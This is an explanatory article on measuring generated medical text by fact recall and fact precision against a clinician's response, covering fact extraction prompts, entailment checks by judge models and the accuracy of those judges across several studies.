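# Measuring Generated Medical Text by the Facts It Shares with a Clinician's Response

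## What the metric measures and where it came from

Fact recall and fact precision are two scores for comparing a medical text that a language model wrote or edited (the generated response) with one that a clinician wrote for the same purpose (the reference response). The text may be a reply to a patient's message, a note on a visit or a summary of a scan. An evaluator splits both texts into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks every fact against the other text. Fact recall is the share of facts in the reference response that also appear in the generated response. Fact precision is the share of facts in the generated response that the reference response supports. Physicians can do this by hand, but it takes time and money, so in recent work a language model usually splits the texts and checks the facts. The language model that checks the facts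 is called the judge model.

### Scoring one pair by hand

Suppose a man writes to his surgeon three weeks after his prostate was removed to ask when he can ride his bike again and what he can take for the soreness. The surgeon replies: "No cycling until six weeks after surgery. Walking is fine. Ibuprofen 400 mg for soreness, with food."

A language model rewrites this in a warmer tone: "I'm sorry you're stuck off the bike, that must be frustrating. Please wait until six weeks after surgery before you ride. Walking is fine in the meantime, and you can take 400 mg of ibuprofen for soreness. A seat with more cushioning will help when you start again. Do book a check-up before your first ride."

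The opening sentence of sympathy has no medical content and yields no fact. The rest splits like this:

| Fact in the physician's reply | Does the generated reply entail it? | Fact in the generated reply | Does the physician's reply entail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not cycle until six weeks after surgery | Yes | Do not cycle until six weeks after surgery | Yes |
| Walking is fine | Yes | Walking is fine | Yes |
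| Take ibuprofen for soreness | Yes | Take ibuprofen for soreness | Yes |
| The ibuprofen dose is 400 mg | Yes | The ibuprofen dose is 400 mg | Yes |
| Take the ibuprofen with food | No | A seat with more cushioning will help | No |
| | | Book a check-up before the first ride | No |

The generated reply keeps four of the physician's five facts, so fact recall is 0.80. The physician's reply supports four of the six generated facts, so fact precision is 0.67. The missing advice about food is an omission. The seat and the check-up are unsupported additions, even if both are good advice. The seat is a realistic example, because *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists almost the same sentence among the facts that a model added to a real physician's reply.

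A text entails a fact if the fact must be true whenever the text is true. *FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a scan report that reads "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan." This sentence entails that there is fluid around the left lung, but the presence of fluid doesn't entail that it has increased. Because entailment in one direction doesn't guarantee it in the other, the evaluator has to check both.

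Let d be the reference response and C the set of facts in it, and let d' be the generated response and C' its set of facts. The bars in |C| mean "the number of facts in C". For a single pair:

Fact recall = (1/|C|) × the number of facts in C that d' entails

Fact precision = (1/|C'|) × the number of facts in C' that d entails

Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example, F1 is 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A generated reply that said only "Walking is fine" would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, giving an F1 of 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6.

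Neither formula distinguishes between contradicting a fact and not mentioning it. If the model had written 800 mg instead of 400 mg, its reply would not support the physician's dose and the physician's response would not support the model's dose, giving a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.50. A reply that omitted the dose and added one more harmless tip would get the same scores.

### Why counting shared words fails

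The older automatic method counts the words that the two texts share. The best-known scores of this kind are the ROUGE family, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004) to compare machine summaries with human ones. They count overlapping words, word pairs and n-grams (runs of n words), and ROUGE-1 counts only single words.

If the original instruction is "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen with food," a copy with 800 in place of 400 shares six of its seven words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.86. "Ibuprofen 400 mg, with a meal" is correct but gets 0.62. ROUGE-1 gives the dose the same weight as "of", and it gives no extra weight to "left", "right" or "no" either. Scores that use longer n-grams can still miss negation. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) pointed out that such scores look at no more than four words at a time, while a negating word can be much further from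 the disease it rules out.

In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) measured how much errors in visit notes lower ROUGE-1 scores. The team works at Suki AI, a company with a note-writing product. They took 40 reference notes from a public benchmark, introduced one error at a time and compared each altered note with its original. Deleting a modifier, such as a dose or a side of the body, lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.007. Swapping the patient's sex lowered it by 0.004, and inserting a made-up normal examination finding lowered it by 0.016. Deleting 15% of the words at random lowered it by 0.081.

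A single error changes few words in a long note, and losing one of fifty facts lowers fact recall by only 0.02, so a small drop in score is not a serious flaw in itself. The more serious problem with ROUGE is that harmless rewording can lower the score as much as a dangerous change, or more. Unlike ROUGE, a fact-level check also lists the facts that failed, so a reader can inspect them.

BERTScore, a later measure, compares words through numerical representations of their meaning in context, so a synonym can earn credit. However, it can still penalise superficial changes more than factual errors. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) altered reference reports of spine MRI scans in controlled ways and recorded how far BERTScore fell. Reversing a negation lowered the score by 6.6% and naming the wrong level of the spine by 5.3%, while paraphrasing lowered it by 6.6% and superficial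 changes of structure by 11.5%. The paraphrase figure is somewhat suspect because their example of a harmless rewording changes "disc bulge" to "disc protrusion", and radiologists use those terms for different findings. This doesn't affect the figure for structural changes. *ReEvalMed* (2025), a study of metrics for medical reports, found BERTScore more tolerant of superficial changes than Palau and colleagues did, but also found that it under-penalises clinically significant errors. The study rated ROUGE-L, the variant based on the longest shared sequence of words, poor on both counts.

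### From physicians' tallies to judge models

People counted facts by hand long before models were used to do it. In the Pyramid method of the 2000s, annotators picked out short units of meaning from several reference summaries and weighted each unit by how many of the references contained it. Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021), in *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries*, name this method as the closest forerunner of their own, simpler procedure. They gave three general practitioners ten clinical reports, each with a reference description and four machine-written ones. The physicians counted the "medical facts" in the reference, in each generated description, and in common between the two. Recall is the number of shared facts divided by the number in the reference, and precision is the number of shared facts divided by the number in the generated description.

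The physicians did not agree well on how many facts a text contained. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.25 for the number of facts in the reference. It was 0.87 for precision and 0.90 for recall, which is encouraging, though ten reports is a very small sample. The physicians also counted how many generated facts were correct according to the full report. This differs from precision. The crudest of the four systems copied the report's first three sentences, so all of its facts were correct, but its precision against the reference was 0.44.

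In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) brought language models into the procedure and replaced the reference text with a knowledge source. They had chatbots write biographies of 183 people and computed the percentage of atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, first with human annotators and then with an automatic estimator whose error was below 2%. They scored facts rather than whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Their definition assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself. The medical formulas above also treat every fact as equally important, although this assumption suits biographies better than prescriptions.

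FActScore measures only precision. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model could raise its score by writing fewer facts, and left recall to future work. *Beyond Precision* (2026) has since added recall for general questions by measuring how many of the facts relevant to a question the answer covers.

Medical evaluations returned sooner to measuring recall and comparing against a human reference. *DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to break both the reference and the generated text into claims, and an evaluator model to judge whether the other text entailed each claim. Its "claim recall" and "claim precision" are the two formulas given above. It applied them to visit notes, summaries of radiology reports and summaries of patients' questions. It treated precision as a measure of conciseness, assuming that the reference contains only what is important and that a true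 but superfluous claim should therefore lower the score. Luo and colleagues use the same ratio to measure invented content. Which interpretation fits depends on the circumstances of the particular comparison.

Munnangi and colleagues used the two scores from DocLens for a different purpose, grading how well a model splits text into facts. They had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into facts, then checked each list of facts only against its source note. Fact precision was the share of facts that the note entailed. Recall was the share of the note's sentences that the whole list of facts entailed.

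Luo and colleagues adapted that work to compare two texts and named the result the MedFactChecking Score. They present checking in both directions as their departure from FactEHR, which is fair, although DocLens had already done it. In the physicians' tally, Moramarco and colleagues used the number of shared facts as the numerator of both fractions, whereas all these entailment versions count the numerators from separate lists, so the two can differ. If the judge model turns "400 mg of ibuprofen for soreness" into one fact on the physician's side and two on the generated side, the same overlap adds one to the physician-side numerator and two to the other.

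### The study of edited replies

Luo and colleagues, most of them at Mayo Clinic and some in its urology department, wanted to know whether a language model could make a physician's reply kinder without changing its medical content. They collected 163 patient questions and the physicians' replies from a hospital's patient portal. All the patients had prostate cancer and had undergone a radical prostatectomy, the removal of the whole prostate, between December 2018 and October 2023. The replies averaged 66 words. The researchers used a language model to estimate that 149 of the 163 questions needed information from the patient's own record, such as a lab result. A model given only the question cannot supply that information, which is a large part of their argument for having a model edit a physician's reply rather than write one from scratch.

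Four models edited the physicians' replies: Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and one each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The simple instruction was to make the reply more empathetic while preserving its meaning and style. A refined version also forbade new medical facts, new follow-up recommendations, extra advice and false reassurance. For comparison, the researchers also had a model answer the few questions that could be answered from general medical knowledge, without seeing the physician's reply. The physician's original reply was the reference in every case.

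Gemini-2.5-Flash extracted the facts, with instructions to skip expressions of sympathy, and made every entailment judgment. The researchers chose it because Munnangi and colleagues had found Gemini strong at both tasks. But Gemini was also judging its own edits alongside those of three competitors, and its edits scored best. Readers cannot tell from this design how much of that lead, if any, comes from the choice of judge.

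The formulas would divide by zero for replies with no medical facts, so a separate rule covers them. If neither text contains a fact, both scores are 1; if only one does, both are 0. The second case is awkward for recall, because when a physician writes only "Glad you're doing well" and the model adds a tip about walking, recall drops to 0 even though the edit lost no medical facts.

### Checking against literature or the patient's record

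A generated fact can be true even if the physician's reply doesn't support it. To find out whether it is, an evaluator has to check it against another source, usually medical literature or the patient's record, and the two checks can give very different results.

In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply, had a language model expand each doctor's reply with explanations and sympathy, and checked the expanded replies in more than one way. When they split these replies into claims using their own method, the doctors' original replies supported 93% of the claims, and passages retrieved from medical literature supported 63%. Claims were wrongly rejected mainly because the search had found no relevant passage, so the remaining 37% should not be read as the share of false claims. Neither percentage covers omissions, since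 the researchers split only the expanded replies into claims, not the doctors' originals.

The gap can be wider still for patient records. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) put 508 questions about hospital patients' charts to nine models. They scored the answers for fact recall and fact precision against model-written references that physicians had verified. Precision ranged from 0.17 to 0.63 across models and set-ups. When the researchers checked the answers to a random sample of 50 queries against the charts, the charts supported 99.2% of the facts. The models had mostly added true details that the references did not include, rather than invented ones.

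A check against the record needs a strict rule about what counts as support. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a fact only if the evidence supplied to the model states or unambiguously paraphrases every meaningful detail; clinical plausibility does not count. Such a check can also catch an error that comparison with a clinician's text cannot. If the physician in the opening example had typed 4,000 mg by mistake, a model that copied the dose would lose no recall or precision. Checking the dose against the prescription in the patient's chart or a pharmacology textbook would reveal the mistake.

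## Splitting a response into atomic facts

When a language model splits a text into facts, it follows instructions called the extraction prompt. The prompt defines what counts as a fact and how much information one fact can hold, so two evaluators with different prompts can give the same pair of responses different scores.

### What the model receives and returns

Luo and colleagues gave the splitting model one reply at a time and asked it to list the independent medical facts in each. They told it to leave out emotional support ("I'm here to help"), non-medical expressions of care ("We care about you"), conversational remarks ("Glad you're doing well") and repetitions of the patient's reported symptoms ("I understand you have pain"). Their edits were meant to add sympathy, so counting sympathetic sentences as facts would have lowered precision for every successful edit. But the exclusions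 can hide a safety problem, because "Don't worry" yields no fact even when the patient has good reason to worry.

The prompt includes two worked examples that show the model how finely to split a response. In the first, a physician reports that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia in the right lung and prescribes antibiotics twice daily for 7 days, opening and closing with a reassuring sentence. The split leaves out the reassurance and lists five facts: the X-ray shows pneumonia, the pneumonia is in the right lung, the patient should start antibiotics, the patient should take them twice a day, and the course lasts 7 days.

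The second example is a sentence from a scan report: "There is a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe." (A consolidation is a patch of lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air.) This also gives five facts: there is a consolidation, it is dense, it is on the left, it is in a lobe, and it is in "the lower portion of the left lobe". The fourth fact adds no information, because every part of the lung belongs to some lobe. The last is wrong, because the left lung has an upper and a lower lobe, and the original sentence means the lower lobe, not the lower part of a single left lobe.

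The model extracted 934 facts from the 163 physician replies, or 5.7 per reply. The replies averaged 4.7 sentences, which gives about 1.2 facts per sentence, close to the pneumonia example's five facts in four sentences.

The splitting model was given the reply but not the patient's question, which makes the rule about repeated symptoms hard to follow. If a reply says "You have a fever, so please come in today," the fever could be something the patient reported or something the physician found in the chart. Short replies also depend on the question for their meaning. The surgeon in the cycling example might have written only "Not until six weeks. Walking is fine." The first sentence then yields a fact that doesn't mention cycling. If the edited reply spells out that the patient should not cycle, the judge model, which isn't given the question either, has no good basis for marking that fact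 as supported by the surgeon's text, so precision falls even though the medical content hasn't changed.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the splitter the user's question, when there is one, to help it resolve vague references. When a long text is split into pieces, the splitter also receives the preceding piece. The question would clearly help with a reply such as "Yes, that dose is fine," which contains no usable fact on its own. However, the main test used biographies written by ChatGPT, so we don't know how much the question would help with terse medical replies.

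### Which statements count

Cahoon and colleagues, who scored answers to questions about hospital charts, define an atomic claim as a single assertion with a subject, a predicate and an object. It must be unambiguous on its own and impossible to divide further. Their prompt tells the model to list only clinically relevant claims, which are claims about symptoms, procedures, tests, medications, diagnoses and clinical locations. The model must leave out providers' names and administrative details, and return an empty list if nothing relevant remains.

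These restrictions make sense for questions about a patient's history. They would work less well for patient portal messages, where "Dr Singh will see you on Monday at nine" may be the most useful sentence. A splitter that treats the appointment as administrative extracts no fact from it, so a generated reply can omit the appointment without lowering its recall.

Huang and colleagues leave out more, because they designed their method, MedScore, to check claims against medical literature. Statements such as "I spoke with your doctor" or "you are experiencing pain" can't be checked this way, so they call them unverifiable and have the splitter skip them. They also have it rewrite instructions as general statements, because the literature contains few imperatives. For example, "Take ibuprofen for your pain" would become something like "taking ibuprofen is helpful for pain".

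That prompt would be a poor choice for comparing a generated reply with a physician's. "Your scan in March was clear" describes a past event in one person's life, so the splitter would probably drop it, even though it may be the sentence the patient most wanted to read. This would happen often, since most of the questions in Luo and colleagues' study depended on the patient's own record. Turning instructions into general statements also weakens them. A generated reply that only mentions that ibuprofen can help with pain would entail the rewritten fact without telling the patient to take any.

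### Conditions, hedges and dates

Medical advice often depends on a condition, and splitting can separate the advice from its condition. In one reply that Huang and colleagues studied, a sentence states that the doctors may recommend a specialist if the tests are rare or uncommon. They gave this sentence to GPT-4o-mini with the original FActScore prompt, which Min and colleagues wrote for biographies. The model returned "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon" as separate facts, though the reply stated neither, and it listed the recommendation without its condition.

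If the splitter drops a condition from a sentence, recall can miss a dangerous change. Suppose a physician writes "Call us if you have a fever," and a model changes this to "Call us if the fever lasts more than three days." If the splitter reduces the physician's sentence to "Call us", the generated reply still entails it, so recall doesn't fall even though the patient is told to wait. If the splitter also produces "You have a fever", recall may fall because the generated reply doesn't make that claim, although the physician never made it either.

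The MedScore prompt tells the model to keep each fact within the conditions of its sentence. Its example for the sentence about specialists is "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful." This keeps the condition but states without qualification that seeing a specialist helps, whereas the original sentence says only that the doctors *may* recommend one. Another example starts from advice to increase activity gradually once soreness begins to subside. The first extracted fact keeps this condition, but the second, "People with soreness should start with small steps", drops the instruction to wait. Huang and colleagues corrected these examples by hand, so a model working alone is unlikely to do better.

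Splitting can also lose warnings. An anonymous Yahoo answer to a question about losing weight quickly mentions starving oneself and taking laxatives, then adds "however do not recommend". MedScore produced three facts from this answer. One is that laxatives are "mentioned as a method for weight loss", and none includes the advice against it. FActScore's prompt produced nine facts from the same answer, including "The recommendation is not being made", which is meaningless on its own, and a remark about the grammar of the word "however".

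Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, have a model extract facts from Thai medical consultations before it writes the visit note. They allow one idea per fact, but a clause that makes no sense alone, such as a cause or a time, stays attached to the main statement. Each fact must be a complete sentence that names its subject, and a fact that comes up several times appears once, in its most specific form. The model also copies out a short passage from the conversation as evidence for each fact. This is a useful habit, because a reader can see at a glance whether a "not" or an "if" has gone missing. (The model then labels each fact by clinical importance.)

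Dates are harder to handle because one date often applies to several findings. Cahoon and colleagues ask for one fact that gives the date and the type of event, such as "A TSH measurement was performed on May 30," and forbid the date in all other facts about that event. (TSH is a hormone that doctors measure to check the thyroid.) If every finding included the date, a single wrong date would make all of them fail. Their judge model must also accept the dated fact whenever the details of the event match, so a wrong date may not lower the score.

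The date rule can miss errors when the same test appears twice. Suppose a patient's TSH was 9 on May 30, which is high, and 3 on July 12, which is normal. The rule gives four facts: a test took place on May 30, a test took place on July 12, the TSH was 9, and the TSH was 3. An answer that swaps the two results gives the same four facts, so it scores 1.0 for both recall and precision even though it describes a patient who is getting worse instead of better. Cahoon and colleagues use a different prompt to build the patient timelines they write their questions from. That prompt converts phrases such as "last week" into calendar dates and attaches a date to every claim, which would expose the swap.

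### How the size of a fact changes the score

The pneumonia reply can be split into the five small facts above or into two sentence-length facts: "The chest X-ray shows pneumonia in the right lung" and "Take antibiotics twice daily for 7 days." A fact fails if any part is missing. The table gives fact recall for the same losses under both splits.

| What the generated reply leaves out | Recall with five small facts | Recall with two sentence-sized facts |
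|---|---|---|
| The 7-day duration | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| The duration and the side of the lung | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0/2 = 0 |
| The whole instruction about antibiotics | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

With sentence-sized facts, leaving out how long to take the antibiotics lowers the score as much as leaving out the antibiotics altogether. Smaller facts more sensibly give the missing antibiotics the larger penalty. But they also make the missing duration look minor, and a score of 0.80 might reassure someone who doesn't look at the list of facts.

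Splitting also decides how much each statement counts. Suppose the splitter cuts statement *i* of the reference response into nᵢ facts, and the generated response keeps a share rᵢ of them. Then

Fact recall = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₖrₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

This score averages the fraction of facts matched in each statement, weighted by the number of facts in the statement. The weights depend on how many adjectives and details a statement has and how finely the model splits it, not on medical judgment.

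A reference response might contain two statements: the dense consolidation in the left lower lobe, which gives five facts, and "Stop taking warfarin" (a blood thinner), which gives one. A generated response that omits only the warfarin instruction has a recall of 5/6, or 0.83, while one that omits only the consolidation has a recall of 1/6, or 0.17. The finding counts five times as much as the instruction, even though continuing the drug might harm the patient.

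Splitting a finding into small facts also gives generous credit to responses with serious errors. If the generated response puts the consolidation in the *right* lower lobe, it still entails that there is a consolidation, that it is dense and that it is in a lobe. The response gets credit for three of the five facts even though the finding is on the wrong side of the body. It would get no credit if the finding were kept as one large fact.

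Precision changes in the same way. The generated reply about cycling had a precision of 4/6, or 0.67. If the splitter had divided the advice to wait six weeks into "do not cycle yet" and "the wait ends six weeks after surgery", the same reply would have had five supported facts out of seven, a precision of 0.71.

Liu and colleagues try to keep the context of a large fact while still giving partial credit, as small facts allow. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attach details as qualifiers. The antibiotic instruction would become "patient, start, antibiotics" with two qualifiers, one for frequency and one for duration. The judge model receives the whole fact at once and marks the parts that are wrong. The subject, relation and object together count as one unit, and each qualifier counts as another, so a fact with m qualifiers is worth m + 1 units. An antibiotic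 instruction with the wrong duration loses one unit out of three. A unit that appears in several facts counts once.

They tested this on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored for accuracy. With one model, their scores differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore, an earlier method that keeps details inside larger claims. The improvement was small but appeared with all five models they tried. Scoring each fact without partial credit did worse. Partial credit is less attractive for conditions in medical advice, though. If "Call us if you have a fever" is split into an instruction and one qualifier, a reply with the wrong condition still gets half the credit.

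Some studies use units of different sizes for recall and precision. To evaluate visit notes, Kalavantavanich and colleagues compute recall over atomic facts, but for precision they judge each statement in the generated note without splitting it. Munnangi and colleagues, who measured recall in sentences, also calculated a version that weights each sentence by its estimated number of facts and gives no weight to fragments such as stray units. This weighting raised GPT-4o's recall on procedure notes from 78.7% to 92.4%, though the extracted facts were the same.

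### How well models split medical text

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of splitting the 300 expanded doctors' replies in their dataset. They used FActScore's prompt, their own prompt, and VeriScore, whose makers trained a model to extract only claims that can be checked. Two annotators then examined every fact from ten of the replies and called a fact valid if it had none of the errors on a list, such as a missing condition, a vague reference or invented content. The figures come from the 2026 version of the work.

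| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per reply | 28.6 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Replies that gave no facts | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Facts the annotators examined | 212 | 86 | 24 |
| Valid facts | 36 (17%) | 64 (74%) | 22 (92%) |
| Facts that lost a condition or detail | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Facts that need outside context | 50 | 3 | 0 |

FActScore's prompt splits this kind of text too finely, and VeriScore misses most of it. MedScore found the most valid facts, but the comparison favours it somewhat. Huang and colleagues developed MedScore's prompt on this dataset and wrote it to avoid the errors that the annotators were counting. In addition, 79 of FActScore's 212 facts counted as unverifiable, often because they described the conversation or the individual patient, and some of those would be usable in a comparison with a clinician's reply.

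Filtering the list afterwards didn't help. Huang and colleagues ran MedScore's facts through Core, a method that removes duplicates and claims the source doesn't support. Core cut the 86 facts to 60, but the share that were valid fell from 74% to 70%, so it removed valid facts about as readily as invalid ones.

The choice of splitter had a large effect on the final scores for the same replies. The doctors' original replies supported 81% of the facts in the expanded replies with FActScore's prompt, 95% with MedScore (93% in the 2025 version of the work), and 94% with VeriScore. VeriScore extracted a third as many facts as MedScore, so a good score can come from a list that leaves out most of the reply.

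Short, informal texts are the hardest to split. VeriScore returned no facts for 54% of the Yahoo answers, which ordinary users wrote, and MedScore returned none for 9%. Some of these answers contain nothing to extract (one is the single word "powder"). But under Luo and colleagues' rule for replies without medical facts, one wrongly empty list can lower both scores to 0, and two can raise them to 1.

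Munnangi and colleagues found similar variation in clinical notes. For discharge summaries, which describe a whole hospital stay, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence, GPT-4o 1.30, Gemini-1.5-Flash 0.98 and the small open model Llama-3 8B 0.60. The models agreed better on nursing notes, where the number of facts in a typical note varied between models by 21% of the average, compared with 45% for discharge summaries. Shorter notes seem to be easier to split consistently, so short replies to patients may be too.

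Medical experts also reviewed a sample of 20 notes. They judged 100% of GPT-4o's facts correct, 96% of Gemini's and 45% of Llama's. Of GPT-4o's facts, 88% made sense on their own and 88% carried a single piece of information, compared with 94% and 81% for Gemini. But the experts judged only one decomposition in 20 complete. Some long notes were split into more than 200 facts that still left out content.

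The figures don't really support Luo and colleagues' decision to choose Gemini based on this study. GPT-4o and o1-mini split both procedure and nursing notes with higher precision and recall than Gemini-1.5-Flash. Luo and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which may well be better, but they would need a new comparison to show it.

Facts that the splitter misses are harder to notice than facts it extracts wrongly, because a wrong fact at least appears on a list where someone can catch it. If the splitter overlooks the physician's advice to take a drug with food, a generated reply can omit that advice without losing recall. If it overlooks an invented tip in the generated reply, precision comes out too high. Luo and colleagues had two machine learning scientists check the facts that the judge model had flagged as lost or added, but this kind of check cannot find statements the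 splitter never extracted. To find those, someone has to compare the original reply with its list of facts.

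## Checking each fact against the other text

The evaluator checks the facts from both lists one at a time. The judge model receives a single fact (the hypothesis) and the full text of the other response (the premise). It returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. The premise is the generated response for fact recall and the clinician's response for fact precision.

### The entailment prompt

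Luo and colleagues used a prompt that Munnangi and colleagues had adapted from DocLens and tuned on 40 examples from clinical notes. It tells the model to return 1 if the premise fully entails the hypothesis, and 0 if the hypothesis contains anything the premise doesn't entail. Luo and colleagues describe the prompt as sorting facts into entailed, contradicted and neutral, but the version in their appendix allows only 1 or 0.

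The model gives no reasons for its answer. Munnangi and colleagues chose this format to save time and money because they had 987,266 pairs to judge. GPT-4o's judgments cost them $10,163, or about one cent each, while splitting all the notes with the same model cost $264. Scoring one model's edits of 163 short replies takes only about 2,200 judgments, or roughly $22 at the same price, so an evaluator of patient messages could afford to ask for a reason with each 0.

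The word "fully" makes the test strict. Munnangi and colleagues gave their human annotators the same rule and illustrated it with the report of increased fluid around the left lung. The claim "a *CT scan* shows increased fluid around the left lung" fails the test because the report doesn't specify the type of scan. A strict test is useful for checking doses, but it also rejects facts over details that nobody would worry about.

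Cahoon and colleagues give their judge model a list of facts from the opposite text as the premise, instead of the text itself. The model has less to read, but the premise lacks any facts the splitter missed. For example, if the splitter skips an answer's sentence about a penicillin allergy, the answer can lose recall for omitting the allergy even though it mentions it.

### Why the two counts of matches differ

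The judge model checks each fact against the other text as a whole instead of matching it to a single fact there, so the number of entailed facts can differ in each direction. In Luo and colleagues' study, Llama's edits of the physicians' replies entailed 743 of the 934 facts in those replies, while the replies entailed 970 of the 1,230 facts in the edits.

Uneven splitting explains part of the gap between 743 and 970. The direction of entailment can also produce a difference, even when each side has exactly one fact:

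| Physician's fact | Generated fact | Does the generated reply keep the physician's fact? | Does the physician's reply support the generated fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 400 mg of ibuprofen | Take ibuprofen | No | Yes |
| Take ibuprofen | Take 400 mg of ibuprofen | Yes | No |
| Take 400 mg of ibuprofen | Take two 200 mg tablets of ibuprofen | Yes | No |
| Take 400 mg of ibuprofen | Take 800 mg of ibuprofen | No | No |

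A reply that is vaguer than the physician's loses recall but keeps its precision, while a more specific reply has the opposite problem. For example, two 200 mg tablets add up to the physician's 400 mg dose, but a strict judge rejects the tablet detail because the physician never specified it.

Repetition can raise precision because several generated facts can match the same sentence. The generated reply about cycling had four supported facts out of six, a precision of 0.67. If it had repeated the six-week wait twice more in different words, and the splitter had listed each repetition, its precision would have been six out of eight, or 0.75, with the same two unsupported tips. Removing duplicates from the list before scoring prevents this.

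### Telling a contradiction from an omission

If the prompt allows only 1 or 0, the model gives a 0 to both a doubled dose of ibuprofen and a harmless tip about a cushioned seat. To tell them apart, someone has to read the rejected facts or ask the model another question.

Kalavantavanich and colleagues evaluate visit notes using three labels: "matched", "missing details" and "not found". If a note includes a drug but omits its dose, the evaluator can choose "missing details" instead of "not found". However, there is no separate label for a wrong dose, and the evaluator has to decide how much credit a partial match deserves.

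Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, count contradictions separately. Their dataset contains questions that patients asked on K Health, an online medical platform. Physicians wrote answers to 201 of them, and other physicians split these answers into 1,589 statements with help from GPT-4. A judge model, also GPT-4, then decides whether a generated answer entails each statement, contradicts it or does neither. One score is the share of essential statements that the answer entails. The other, which they call the hallucination rate, is

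Hallucination rate = the number of the physician's statements that the generated answer contradicts

They average this over all the questions. In one case, the physician warned that combining Buspar, an anxiety drug, with Zoloft, an antidepressant, may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. According to the generated answer, the two drugs have no known major interactions. Here the physician's warning counts as a contradiction, whereas a binary output would give it a 0, the same as a warning the model had omitted.

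Under the prompt for this check, the judge model should not report a contradiction when the two texts are merely unrelated. In one worked example, an answer lists two possible causes of pain in the lower right abdomen and leaves out appendicitis. This isn't a contradiction, because the answer doesn't rule out appendicitis. In another, the answer's advice for people with diabetes is to limit sweets to once or twice a week, while the advice in the reference statement is to avoid them. The prompt labels this a contradiction, although some physicians might regard it as a difference of emphasis.

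Contradictions were much rarer than omissions. Each system contradicted between about 30 and about 114 of the physicians' 1,589 statements. The system that contradicted the fewest still left out more than a third of the essential ones. A binary recall score would count these few contradictions together with hundreds of omissions.

The name "hallucination rate" is misleading because the score counts only conflicts with what the physician wrote. A false claim about a drug the physician never mentioned doesn't affect it. An empty answer gets a perfect score, as Manes and colleagues acknowledge. The score is therefore useful alongside fact precision but can't replace it.

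### How accurate judge models are

Munnangi and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the judge after comparing five models on 2,468 clinical pairs that experts had labelled. GPT-4o had an F1 of 93.2% and Gemini-1.5-Flash 92.6%. Llama-3 8B had only 58.8% because it missed more than half of the entailed facts. Since Gemini's score was close to GPT-4o's, Luo and colleagues' decision to use Gemini is easier to defend for judging facts than for splitting text into them.

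Seven clinical experts then labelled another 1,036 pairs to test GPT-4o. It accepted 96.1% of the facts that the experts considered entailed (its sensitivity), but it also accepted about 35% of those they didn't (a specificity of 64.7%). Its overall accuracy was still 86.7% because most of the facts in the test were entailed.

A lenient judge makes poor responses look better than they are. If p is the true share of supported facts, the share that the judge model reports will be, on average,

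Measured share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

With GPT-4o's figures, a system whose true precision is 0.80 would score 0.84, and one whose true precision is 0.50 would score 0.66. The real gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.18. An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge model's error rates have to be measured on texts similar to the ones being evaluated, because they can vary with the kind of text. With the same prompt, GPT-4o accepted 95.7% of the entailed facts in the 2,468 clinical pairs but 76.0% in MedNLI, an older set of statements about patients' medical histories.

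Cahoon and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on 60 answers to questions about patients' charts. They used ten of the answers, labelled by one annotator, to improve the prompt. Two annotators then independently labelled the other 50. The researchers measured agreement on individual facts with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

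| Who is compared | Kappa for recall | Kappa for precision |
|---|---|---|
| The two human annotators | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| The judge model and annotator 1 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| The judge model and annotator 2 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

For precision, the judge model agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. For recall it did slightly worse, and the annotators also agreed less. This may be because the generated answers contained more material than the references, so there was more text to search for each fact. Kappa doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes were mostly lenient or mostly strict, so it can't be used in the correction above.

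Manes and colleagues had three physicians label 402 statements as entailed, contradicted or neither. Pairs of physicians agreed 83.2% of the time, and the judge model agreed with the majority 83.0% of the time. They conclude that the model is comparable to a human annotator, but the two percentages measure different things. Each physician's vote helps decide the majority, so physicians agree with the majority more often than with one another. If no statement received three different labels, the average physician agreed with the majority about 92% of the time. Some of the gap between 92% and the model's 83.0% exists because physicians' own votes count toward the majority, but the model may still be somewhat less reliable than a physician.

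### Auditing the facts that failed

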